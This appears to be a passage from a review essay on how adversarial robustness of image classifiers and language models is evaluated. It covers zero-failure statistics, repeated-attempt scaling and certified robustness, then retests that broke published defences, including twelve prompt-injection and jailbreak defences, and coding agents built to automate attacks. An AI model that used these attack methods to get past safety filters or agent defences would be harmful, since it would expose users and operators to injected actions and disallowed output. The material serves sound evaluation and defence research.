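The problems are harder to solve partly because a program can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel. There is also no formula for "harmful" whose gradient the program could follow, so researchers often optimise a stand-in, such as the probability that the reply begins with an agreeable phrase. Rando and colleagues report that such searches are close to random and that people still find the worst inputs more reliably. The claim about people may be out of date, because OpenAI has since described an attacking model that did better than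 its human testers, according to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

Evaluation suffers from weak judges and from hosted models that change without notice. If a defence filters the model's answers with a classifier and the tester uses a very similar classifier as the judge, the filter removes nearly everything the judge would have flagged. The measured attack success rate is then close to zero, however much harmful text both classifiers miss.

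The paper rates six research areas against seven such difficulties. Poisoning has all seven. Jailbreaks, prompt injections and unlearning (making a model forget something) have six each, and membership inference has three. The rating for prompt injection seems too harsh on one point. The paper counts defining success as a difficulty, but it also says that the attacker's goal is often clear and that a tester can measure directly whether, for instance, an email was sent. Tests of agents can therefore have a better oracle than tests of chatbots, even though the space of possible attacks is just as large.

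Rando and colleagues also discuss objections. One is that the field may only look worse because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that jailbreaks may be an easier problem than adversarial images, since a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. They also address the observation that newer models are harder to attack, answering that average resistance has improved but worst-case resistance has hardly changed.

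Their claim that the worst case has stayed the same is hard to reconcile with their complaint that nobody can measure it reliably. The abstract is more careful than the title and warns only that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress". They argue much more convincingly that progress is hard to measure than that there has been none. They recommend that researchers seeking scientific understanding work on narrow, formally defined problems, and that demonstrations of real vulnerabilities be judged separately, by the harm they reveal.

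### No failures in 300 trials

Statistics can turn a clean result into a number. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

After about 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

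The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If the tester picked 300 prompts at random from a public collection, the bound covers only that collection. A real attacker chooses prompts because they work, and may use a method invented after the collection was published. Testing more prompts from the same collection does not remove this limitation.

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a system card (a test report) for its model Claude Opus 5. The company tried prompt injections in 129 browser scenarios, ten times each, with its strongest safeguards switched on, and none succeeded. The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. Counting all 1,290 attempts as separate trials would lower the bound to 0.23%, but ten attempts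 in one scenario share the same page, task and tools, so they provide less information than ten scenarios. Anthropic also selected the scenarios, so even the 2.3% bound holds only for attacks much like the ones it chose.

### Repeated attempts

Most tests of language models find some failures, and the question is then what a low rate means when an attacker can try again. According to The Decoder, about 3.8% of OpenAI's stronger prompt injections still succeeded against its model GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts are independent and equally likely to work, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ:

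1 − 0.962¹⁰ ≈ 0.32 and 1 − 0.962¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

A success rate that looks small in a report thus makes at least one success nearly certain over 100 attempts. The same calculation gave an 80% chance for ten hostile messages to the email assistant.

Independence often fails, however. Suppose that an attack works 38% of the time on 10 tasks and never on the other 90. The average is again 3.8%, but after 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has succeeded on only 10% of tasks instead of 98%. More generally, when tasks differ in difficulty, putting the average into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ gives too high a figure, because the curve flattens out as p grows and further attempts on the easiest tasks soon add little.

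Published results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic describes the benchmark as a set of attacks chosen because they had worked on several models. The other measurements below come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.

| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Independence formula | Measured |
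|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use, no extra safeguards | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

In the last row, all the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios. The attack worked about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the other 13, so the average of 0.54% doesn't describe any of the scenarios well.

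Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single probability p with a spread of probabilities across requests, using a standard family of curves called the Beta distribution. For large N, the success rate is then approximately

1 − C · N^(−α),

where C and α depend on how the probabilities are spread. If α is 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve the share of requests that still hold out. From 100 attempts per request, their best method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that rankings can reverse. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini had the lower success rate in a single attempt but was ahead by the fifteenth. The fitted values apply only to one combination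 of attack, model, judge and set of requests.

Other departures from independence can help or hinder the attacker. If the attacker sends the same text to a model that always gives the same answer, 100 attempts achieve no more than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore argues that such figures are meaningful only if the attempts differ through random changes in the prompt or in the model's behaviour. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance next time, so the success rate can rise faster than the formula predicts. An operator who notices the first 20 attempts may block the account.

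### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a certain size alters the classifier's answer for a particular image. Certificates therefore give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. If 30% of the test images are both correctly classified and certified, and the best attack leaves 50% correctly classified, true robust accuracy lies between 30% and 50%. Most certification methods may fail to certify an image that is robust.

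Randomised smoothing is the best-known method for large networks. The developer takes an ordinary classifier f, adds random noise to many copies of the image, and returns the class that f chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer can't change for any alteration with a Euclidean size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

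Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common class under noise, and p_B is that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

R = 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof works by finding the worst-case classifier. When an attacker moves the image, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the old and new clouds overlap. Among all classifiers that assign 90% of the original cloud to the top class, the one that loses most after a move of size d has a straight boundary at right angles to the move. It still assigns a share of Φ(1.28 − d/σ) of the new cloud to the top class. This share is about 68% at d = 0.4 and falls to 50% only at d = 0.64. Any real network that starts at 90% does at least as well, so the proof doesn't depend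 on how the network works inside.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of Euclidean size 0.64 could alter a single value by 163 of the 255 steps, or 1,000 values by about five steps each. A limit of 0.64 doesn't cover the threat model in RobustBench's best-known ranking, which allows all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 8/255, for a Euclidean size of up to 1.74.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this took 110 seconds per image, or about 15 hours for the 500 images they certified. Even if every copy gets the same label, the reasoning used for the 300 trials shows only that p_A is above 0.001^(1/100,000), which limits the radius to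 about 4σ. The method also reduces accuracy. At a radius of 0.5, the smoothed classifier was certifiably right on 49% of images and right on 67% without an attack. At a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

Researchers have tried to apply smoothing to language models. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the replies. Its original certificate holds only if a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this is rarely true, since attack success rates fall gradually as more characters change, and proposed a certificate that requires only a high probability of failure. That probability has to be measured on known attacks, so the certificate may not hold for attacks nobody has tried.

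In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead remove random parts of the user's text and guarantee a stable result if the attacker changes no more than a certain number of elements. Their method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. Other 2026 proposals include *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* and *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*.

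A guarantee that holds only up to a set number of changed elements suits attacks that add a short string of gibberish to a forbidden request. It is of little use against a user who rewrites the request as a scene in a novel, because hardly any of the original words remain. For agents, ordinary code outside the model can provide a stronger guarantee. If that code prevents the email assistant from sending anything without the user's approval, a hostile message cannot bypass the check, however it is worded, provided the code is correct and the user reads what they approve.

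### The comparison with a network scan

These limits aren't special to machine learning, since a clean network scan doesn't prove that a network has no flaws either. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that conventional security also has to deal with faults that come and go and with programs too large to understand. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues add that new attacks in computer security also come mainly from human ingenuity, with tools such as Metasploit helping.

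A clean result rules out more in conventional security testing than in tests of machine-learning defences. A scanner with login access to a server can establish fairly reliably that the server doesn't run the version of Log4j affected by Log4Shell. Its report covers a known list of separate flaws, and an engineer can also confirm a software repair by reading the code. A chatbot that refuses 300 known jailbreaks may still accept one of them when it is reworded or tried again, so the test doesn't fully exclude even the attacks on its list.

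A patched server may really be free of every flaw on the scanner's list, but researchers have usually found new attacks on defended models when they looked hard enough. A clean result for a model is therefore more likely to come from a weak attack. Image classifiers are a partial exception, because for small changes to a picture a tester can combine an attack with a certificate to get upper and lower limits on the model's robustness. A network scan doesn't provide such limits.

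## Experiments that retested published defences

Several teams have attacked defences that had passed their designers' own tests, and most of the defences failed. These retests also show why the original tests missed the weaknesses, and how many of those weaknesses software could have caught.

### Nine defences from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) retested the defences in all nine papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Because the team didn't pick easy targets, the outcome is close to a failure rate for such defences at that conference.

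"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) retested nine defences under the threat models stated in their own papers. Seven relied on gradient masking, which denies the attacker a useful gradient but doesn't eliminate adversarial images. Six of these failed completely and one failed partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks couldn't reduce their accuracy below what their papers claimed. The stronger one kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

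Athalye and colleagues found three causes of gradient masking. Some defences contain a step, such as rounding, that has no usable gradient. Others use randomness, so the gradient from a single run points in a poor direction. A third group passes the image through a long loop of calculations, which makes the gradient extremely small or extremely large.

One defence randomly resized and padded each image, making new choices every time. Its designers said that attacking all the possible choices was "computationally impossible". The retest used an attack that averaged the gradient over a sample of the choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

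Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers measured 80% robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. The retest measured 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone, because the attack used in training was too weak for the model to learn much from it. The original paper contained a warning sign, since a black-box attack had reduced accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack did.

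### How rounding stops the standard attack

Suppose that a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16, on the scale from 0 to 255, before the classifier receives the image. The rounding is supposed to erase small adversarial changes. A value of 100 becomes 96, and so do 99 and 101. A slight change to the pixel therefore makes no difference to the loss. If r is the rounding step, the chain rule gives

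dL(r(x))/dx = L′(r(x)) · r′(x) = L′(96) · 0 = 0.

When the gradient is zero, projected gradient descent leaves the image unchanged, even after 40 steps. The software then reports no successful attacks, and robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. That figure looks excellent but doesn't show that the attack left the image unchanged.

To restore the attack, the tester keeps the rounding when running the classifier but treats r(x) as x when computing the gradient, which replaces r′ = 0 with 1. This approximation is reasonable because r(x) is always close to x. Athalye and colleagues call the method backward pass differentiable approximation. If L′(96) is positive and the step size is 2, the first step raises the pixel value to 102, which still rounds to 96, and the second raises it to 104, which rounds up to 112. The tester has changed the pixel by only 4, but rounding has enlarged the change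 the classifier receives to 16.

The substitute gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. The attack still defeated two real defences of this kind, one that reduced the number of colour levels in photographs and one that used JPEG compression. The strongest defences in the same paper also involved randomness. Their accuracy stayed above 60% in their designers' tests but fell to 0% when the retest combined the substitute gradient with averaging.

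### Better tests with the same outcome

Researchers responded by testing new defences more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reported the results for every one. All thirteen failed, and most gave no extra robustness.

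For each defence, the team read the paper and the code, guessed where the weakness might be, and tried the simplest attack that could exploit it. They needed no new techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that had broken another defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a loss that was poorly matched to the attack's goal, so even a perfect search would have failed.

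Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that no one fixed attack works against every defence. It does not rule out a program that reads each defence and chooses among strategies, as the team did.

Before submitting their paper, the researchers contacted the designers of all thirteen defences. One group did not respond, and the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. Replies to the 2018 retest had been more qualified. One team said its defence might be stronger against an attacker who lacked full details of the process, and another said it had never intended its detector as a defence.

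*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that run an optimisation on every incoming image, either to clean the image or to adjust the model. RobustBench excludes models with such defences. The retest used CIFAR-10 and limited perturbations to 8/255, or 2/255 for Chen's defence.

| Designers | Reported robust accuracy | After the retest | Same model without the defence | Computing time per image |
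|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Chen and colleagues | 50% | 5.6% | 0% | 59 times |
| Wu and colleagues | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 518 times |
| Qian and colleagues | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 times |
| Hwang and colleagues | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
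| Mao and colleagues | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% | 176 times |

Four of the defences made their models less robust. Yoon's defence improved greatly on an unprotected model, but adversarial training does better without the extra computing time on each image. Croce and colleagues had to rebuild Chen's defence from an incomplete description, and their copy reached only 34.5% under the designers' own kind of attack, so part of that drop may come from the copy.

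Alfarra's defence raised the robustness score without making the classifier more robust. It alters each image to make the classifier more confident in the answer it already favours. This can't correct a wrong answer, but it makes the confidence scores useless to an attacker. An attack that used only the final label succeeded equally often with and without the defence.

A standard tool, AutoAttack, contributed to some of the errors because it was used for a purpose it was not designed for. Kang's team used it to compute attack images on the underlying classifier, then tried those images on the defended version. By default, AutoAttack returns the original photograph whenever its attack fails. The underlying classifier was already fairly robust, so most of the "attack images" were untouched photographs. The defended model scored 60.9% on these images, but only 52.2% when Croce's team altered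 every image as much as the limit allowed.

### Failures that software can detect

Many of these mistakes leave traces while the attack runs. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, built automatic checks for six of them:

| Failure | What the software checks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Substitute gradient |
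| Unstable gradient | The loss varies by 10% or more within a tiny distance of the image | Average over many runs |
| Discarded success | The attack found an adversarial image but returned a later, harmless one | Return the best image found |
| Search ended too early | The loss was still improving by 1% or more over the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Attack not adaptive | The image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
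| Search stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Choose another loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the third failure in the implementations of projected gradient descent that Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and torchattacks then supplied. A short code wrapper around the attack can correct it automatically.

The team tried the checks on seven defences to see whether the software would have warned of faulty tests in time. Other researchers had already shown that the published tests of most of these defences were faulty. The software raised an alarm for all seven. One defence scored 48% under a ten-step attack but 0% when the team used 100 steps. Another fell from 95% to 1% once the attack avoided a numerical error. A third, a detector that team member Angelo Sotgiu had helped to design, fell from 75% to 3%. The checks raised no alarm on two models whose tests were sound. The team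 used only 100 images for each result, and in most cases already knew what had gone wrong.

The checks also flagged six more recent models, most of them from RobustBench. An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should always succeed, because it could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Yet the standard attacks, run without a limit, failed on at least two of the ten images tried for each model. This suggests that a better attack could lower the published scores, though it doesn't prove that they are far off.

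Pintor and colleagues say that the remedies for the last two failures are hard to automate, so software can detect that an attack isn't adaptive, but a person has to adapt it. The absence of warnings doesn't prove that a defence is robust. Because the checks follow a gradient-based search, they don't help someone testing a chatbot through its supplier's online interface.

### Twelve language-model defences

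In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a retest of twelve defences for language models. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of whom had worked on the earlier retests. They argued that testing had got worse since the work on images, because designers of defences were replaying old lists of jailbreaks and prompt injections, or running general-purpose attacks with little computing power and without adapting them to the defence.

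The twelve defences use four approaches. Some add instructions to the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Others train the model on examples of attacks. A third group, filters, use a separate classifier to flag suspicious text. The rest rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. MELON, for example, runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an instruction hidden in the data.

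The team also used four families of attack, all of which propose a text, score the result, keep the best attempts and try again. Gradient methods compute which word fragments to change. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model makes five attempts per session, and training updates its parameters according to the scores. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries. The fourth family relied on human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

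| Approach | Defence | Attack success rate in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
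| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. MetaSecAlign's, for instance, was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The filter figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the MELON figures are for Meta's Llama 3.3.

The team compared people with software on the 29 scenarios that both had attacked. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them (20 of 29), while in every scenario at least one person succeeded. However, this compares one run of the search attack with a crowd of up to 500 people. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack. The comparison therefore shows that the search attack missed weaknesses that people could find, but not that a typical skilled person would beat it.

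### Budgets, benchmarks and omissions

The attack success rates can't be used to rank the twelve defences. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, so some rates measure harmful answers, others unauthorised actions by agents, and others whether the model printed a set phrase. They also chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. This is a fair way to test whether a defence can be broken, but the results give little indication of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

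By design, the experiments set no tight limit on the attacker's resources. Some attackers also received information that an outsider might not have, such as a filter's confidence score. The lack of a tight limit matters less for the search attack. When that attack succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. An attacker could easily make that many queries unless the operator quickly blocked suspicious accounts.

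The team says that added instructions give no improvement over an undefended model, but this fits only three of the four models they tested. Against the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without any defence and in 47% with Spotlighting. The team expects a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible but untested in the paper.

A more important limit is that the team left out defences such as CaMeL, which make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so that hidden instructions can't change the plan. The team skipped these because its attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. It adds that this design suits only some tasks, since an agent often needs to read a message before it can know what to do. Even so, the results cover defences that leave the decision to a model and don't extend to those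 that restrict what an agent can do.

### The case against static tests

The undefended models in the same experiment provide the strongest evidence against static tests. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search attack succeeded against the undefended model in three of four scenarios. A designer who used the fixed attack to test a defence on that model alone would have reported a perfect score and could have credited it to the defence.

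Fixed lists of attacks also become less useful as designers use them, because a team may train its defence on published attacks and then test it on similar ones. In most machine learning, a model that has learned its examples too closely may still work well on similar cases, but an attacker looks for different ones. Nasr and colleagues observed that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

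Later work found a smaller version of the same effect. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest static attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. The average attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on a small Qwen model, and by 11.5 percentage points on a small Llama model. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had done well in the static tests, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time, which is still lower than in the 2025 retest. The paper also proposes a new defence, which creates an incentive to stress the faults of earlier ones. The smaller effect suggests that attacks described as "adaptive" vary widely in strength.

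Static tests still have the practical advantage that anyone can repeat them exactly. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that new adaptive attacks are hard to compare with earlier ones because few come with code that others can run. Its attack found a working injection within 25 queries in six of the 80 AgentDojo scenarios from the 2025 retest. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which used up to 800 queries. Static tests are therefore still useful for checking that an old weakness hasn't returned, but passing them is poor evidence that a new defence works.

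### People and programs

Nasr and colleagues argue that image classifiers were an exception to the pattern in conventional security, where people find most new attacks. Programs such as projected gradient descent needed little computation and found adversarial images far more reliably than any person could. Researchers expected the same success with language models, but the programs were slow and needed a lot of computation, and expert users routinely did better. One well-known method, greedy coordinate gradient, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce a string of 20 word fragments.

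On this account, the tools for image classifiers could find new failures without human ingenuity, which conventional penetration-testing tools could not. The later tools for language models needed human ingenuity about as much as the conventional ones did. In the earlier retests, though, even the work on image classifiers was only partly automatic. Programs did the searching, but people still had to notice that a defence rounded its inputs or returned misleading scores, and then rewrite the attack.

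The claim about language models applies to 2025, when the best automated attack in the study missed 9 of 29 scenarios that people solved. Attacking models have improved since. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the strongest attacker in the agent-swarm experiments. It was also the most robust target, resisting 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget.

### Which defences have held

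Other teams have confirmed parts of the 2025 result. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% success against Circuit Breakers, after making three changes to an attack that the defence's designers had used. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight prompt-injection defences in 2025, with a success rate above 50% against each.

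Adversarial training and randomised smoothing are still the defences for image classifiers that have held up under retesting. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training becomes harder to apply as models grow and doesn't protect against kinds of input change not used in training.

For language models, the defences that have held best so far are outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that tried to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems, revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a check in ordinary program code, which inspected each reply before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result may not carry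 over to stopping an agent from misusing its email, which is a much broader task than keeping known secrets out of a reply.

Defences that restrict an agent's actions, such as CaMeL and Progent, need the same kind of retest. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for one. The attacker knows the rules the defence enforces and may try to disguise where data came from or persuade the user to approve a harmful action. The test also measures how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes and how often it asks the user for approval, since people who receive too many requests may stop reading them.

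## Experiments on automating the attacker

If Tramèr and colleagues are right that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, a company can buy software to run attacks but still needs an expert to adapt them to its defence. Several teams have since tried to automate this step, first for image classifiers and later for language models and agents.

### Searching over known components

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) observed in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* that experts mostly build adaptive attacks from the same parts. They sorted these parts into three groups: attack algorithms and their settings, loss functions, and changes that make a model easier to attack. These changes include deleting a layer and using the substitute gradient that defeats rounding.

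Adaptive AutoAttack searches for a combination of model changes and attacks that defeats a given defence. It begins by running one default attack many times, each time with a substitute gradient at a different place in the model or with a different layer removed, and keeps the version on which the attack does best. If a defence rounds its input, for example, the attack fails until the tool tries a substitute gradient at the rounding step. Nobody has to identify rounding as the obstacle beforehand. The tool uses the altered model only to generate images, and an image counts as a success only if it also fools the original, defended model.

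Next, the tool tries many attacks and settings on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter of them, doubles the sample and repeats until one attack remains. It then looks for another attack to use on the images where the first failed. The library deliberately includes some old, weak attacks because one defence's detector missed them in the experiment.

Yao and colleagues tested the tool on 24 defences. It found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of them, and did about as well or slightly better on the rest. Software can therefore adapt an attack to a defence if its library already contains the parts the attack needs. Yao and colleagues thought that fully automated methods could not invent new kinds of attack, and left that to experts.

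### AutoAdvExBench

A language model can read a defence's code and write new code to attack it, so it isn't limited to a fixed library of attacks. The AutoAdvExBench benchmark, released in March 2025, tests whether language models can break published defences of image classifiers this way.

To collect the defences, Carlini and colleagues started from 612,495 papers. A simple classifier cut these to just over 10,000, and GPT-4o cut those to 1,652. The team picked 211 of these by hand, leaving out near-duplicates, and got 46 to run. These 46 papers gave 51 implementations, since some papers propose several defences and some defences exist in more than one version. The team added 24 implementations from a Google self-study course, which contains short, readable rewrites of defences from the literature.

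An agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit ε on how much it may change each image, and must return altered images. It breaks a defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the originals. If the agent returns the images unchanged, average accuracy is 85.8%.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The team therefore built an agent that works in four steps. It first gets the defended model to classify an image, then makes the gradient available, then takes a single step along the gradient to check that the direction is useful, and finally extends this to a full attack with many steps.

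| Model | Teaching defences broken (of 24) | Real defences broken (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two rows date from March 2025, and Carlini and colleagues added the other two in the version they presented at a conference that July. The 13% is uncertain because the March paper gives the number of broken defences as 6 in one passage and 9 in another.

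The gap between the two columns comes largely from the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11, so half of its 40 failures happened before it had a working copy of the model to attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Such problems would slow a human expert too, but they have little to do with finding a defence's weak point.

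Some failures did involve the expert's step. When a defence gave misleading gradients, the agent could follow them but never recognised that they were misleading, so it never corrected them. In one case it invented a gradient by adding up the pixel values, which ran without errors but was useless. Pintor and colleagues built automatic checks to catch this mistake, so an agent with access to those checks might have done better.

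Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.51 per defence it attempted, or roughly $4 in model fees for each real defence it broke. At that price, a developer could have an agent attack every new defence before publication, even if the agent usually failed.

These scores are out of date. The project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody appears to have published a run with a 2026 model. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that agents' scores on one programming benchmark had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. Much of what stopped the 2025 agents was ordinary programming, so a current agent would probably do a good deal better, though any estimate of how much would be a guess.

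A new run would also be harder to interpret. Other researchers had already published attacks that broke some of these defences, and a newer model's training data may include their papers. This hardly mattered in 2025, because the agents did little better even when the team gave them the attack paper. A stronger model could use what it had learned from the papers, and the benchmark would then partly measure memory. Using newly published defences would avoid the problem.

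### Claudini

The agents in AutoAdvExBench apply standard attacks to unfamiliar code. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) instead asked coding agents to improve the attack algorithms.

The agent starts with working code for more than 30 published attack algorithms and a script that scores any algorithm. In each round, it uses the code and earlier scores to write a new version, then runs the script on it. One run produced 124 versions. The script gives every version the same amount of computation, since an algorithm could otherwise score better just by running longer.

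All these algorithms search for a short string that makes a language model produce a chosen text. The score is a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to produce that text. In one experiment the chosen texts were random, so the agent couldn't benefit from the meaning of a request and had to make the search itself more effective.

To make the comparison fair, the team let Optuna, a standard tuning program, adjust the settings of the older algorithms. The best of these reached a loss of 2.45 on texts not used in the tuning. The agents' results depended heavily on which agent was used. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26 and Kimi K2.6 reached 0.24, but GPT-5.5 only managed 2.10, and GLM-5.1, at 3.64, did worse than the best tuned algorithm.

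The team then tried the new algorithms on two defended models. The first, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, judges whether text breaks a content policy. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best new algorithm had an attack success rate of 80%, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. The second, Meta-SecAlign, was trained to resist prompt injection, but Nasr and colleagues had already broken it by other means. The test used 50 ordinary instructions, and an attack succeeded if the model printed a set word instead of following the instruction. On the larger version of the model, the new algorithms succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best older one.

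The second result is striking because the agents had developed those algorithms on other, smaller models, using random texts, and nobody adapted them to Meta-SecAlign. The attack needed only a better general search. This suggests that some defences look strong only because the available search programs are poor, much as Rando and colleagues suspected when they called such searches close to random.

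In an earlier version of the paper, Panfilov and colleagues reported lower figures for the first target, up to 40% for the new algorithms and at most 10% for existing ones. The revision doubled the agents' result but raised the older methods' result by a larger factor, so the agents' relative advantage shrank. The older attacks evidently had room for improvement, and Panfilov and colleagues now ask anyone who proposes a new attack to compare it with tuned versions of the old ones.

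The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. Most of the 124 versions only changed settings. The best one changed the settings of an algorithm that the agent had made by merging two of its earlier ones, which came from published methods. The closest the agents came to a new idea was a set of mechanisms for freeing a search that got stuck. Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm. They think the loop may be part of the reason, because each step is a complete attack run, whereas a human researcher would test half-formed ideas and look at why they failed.

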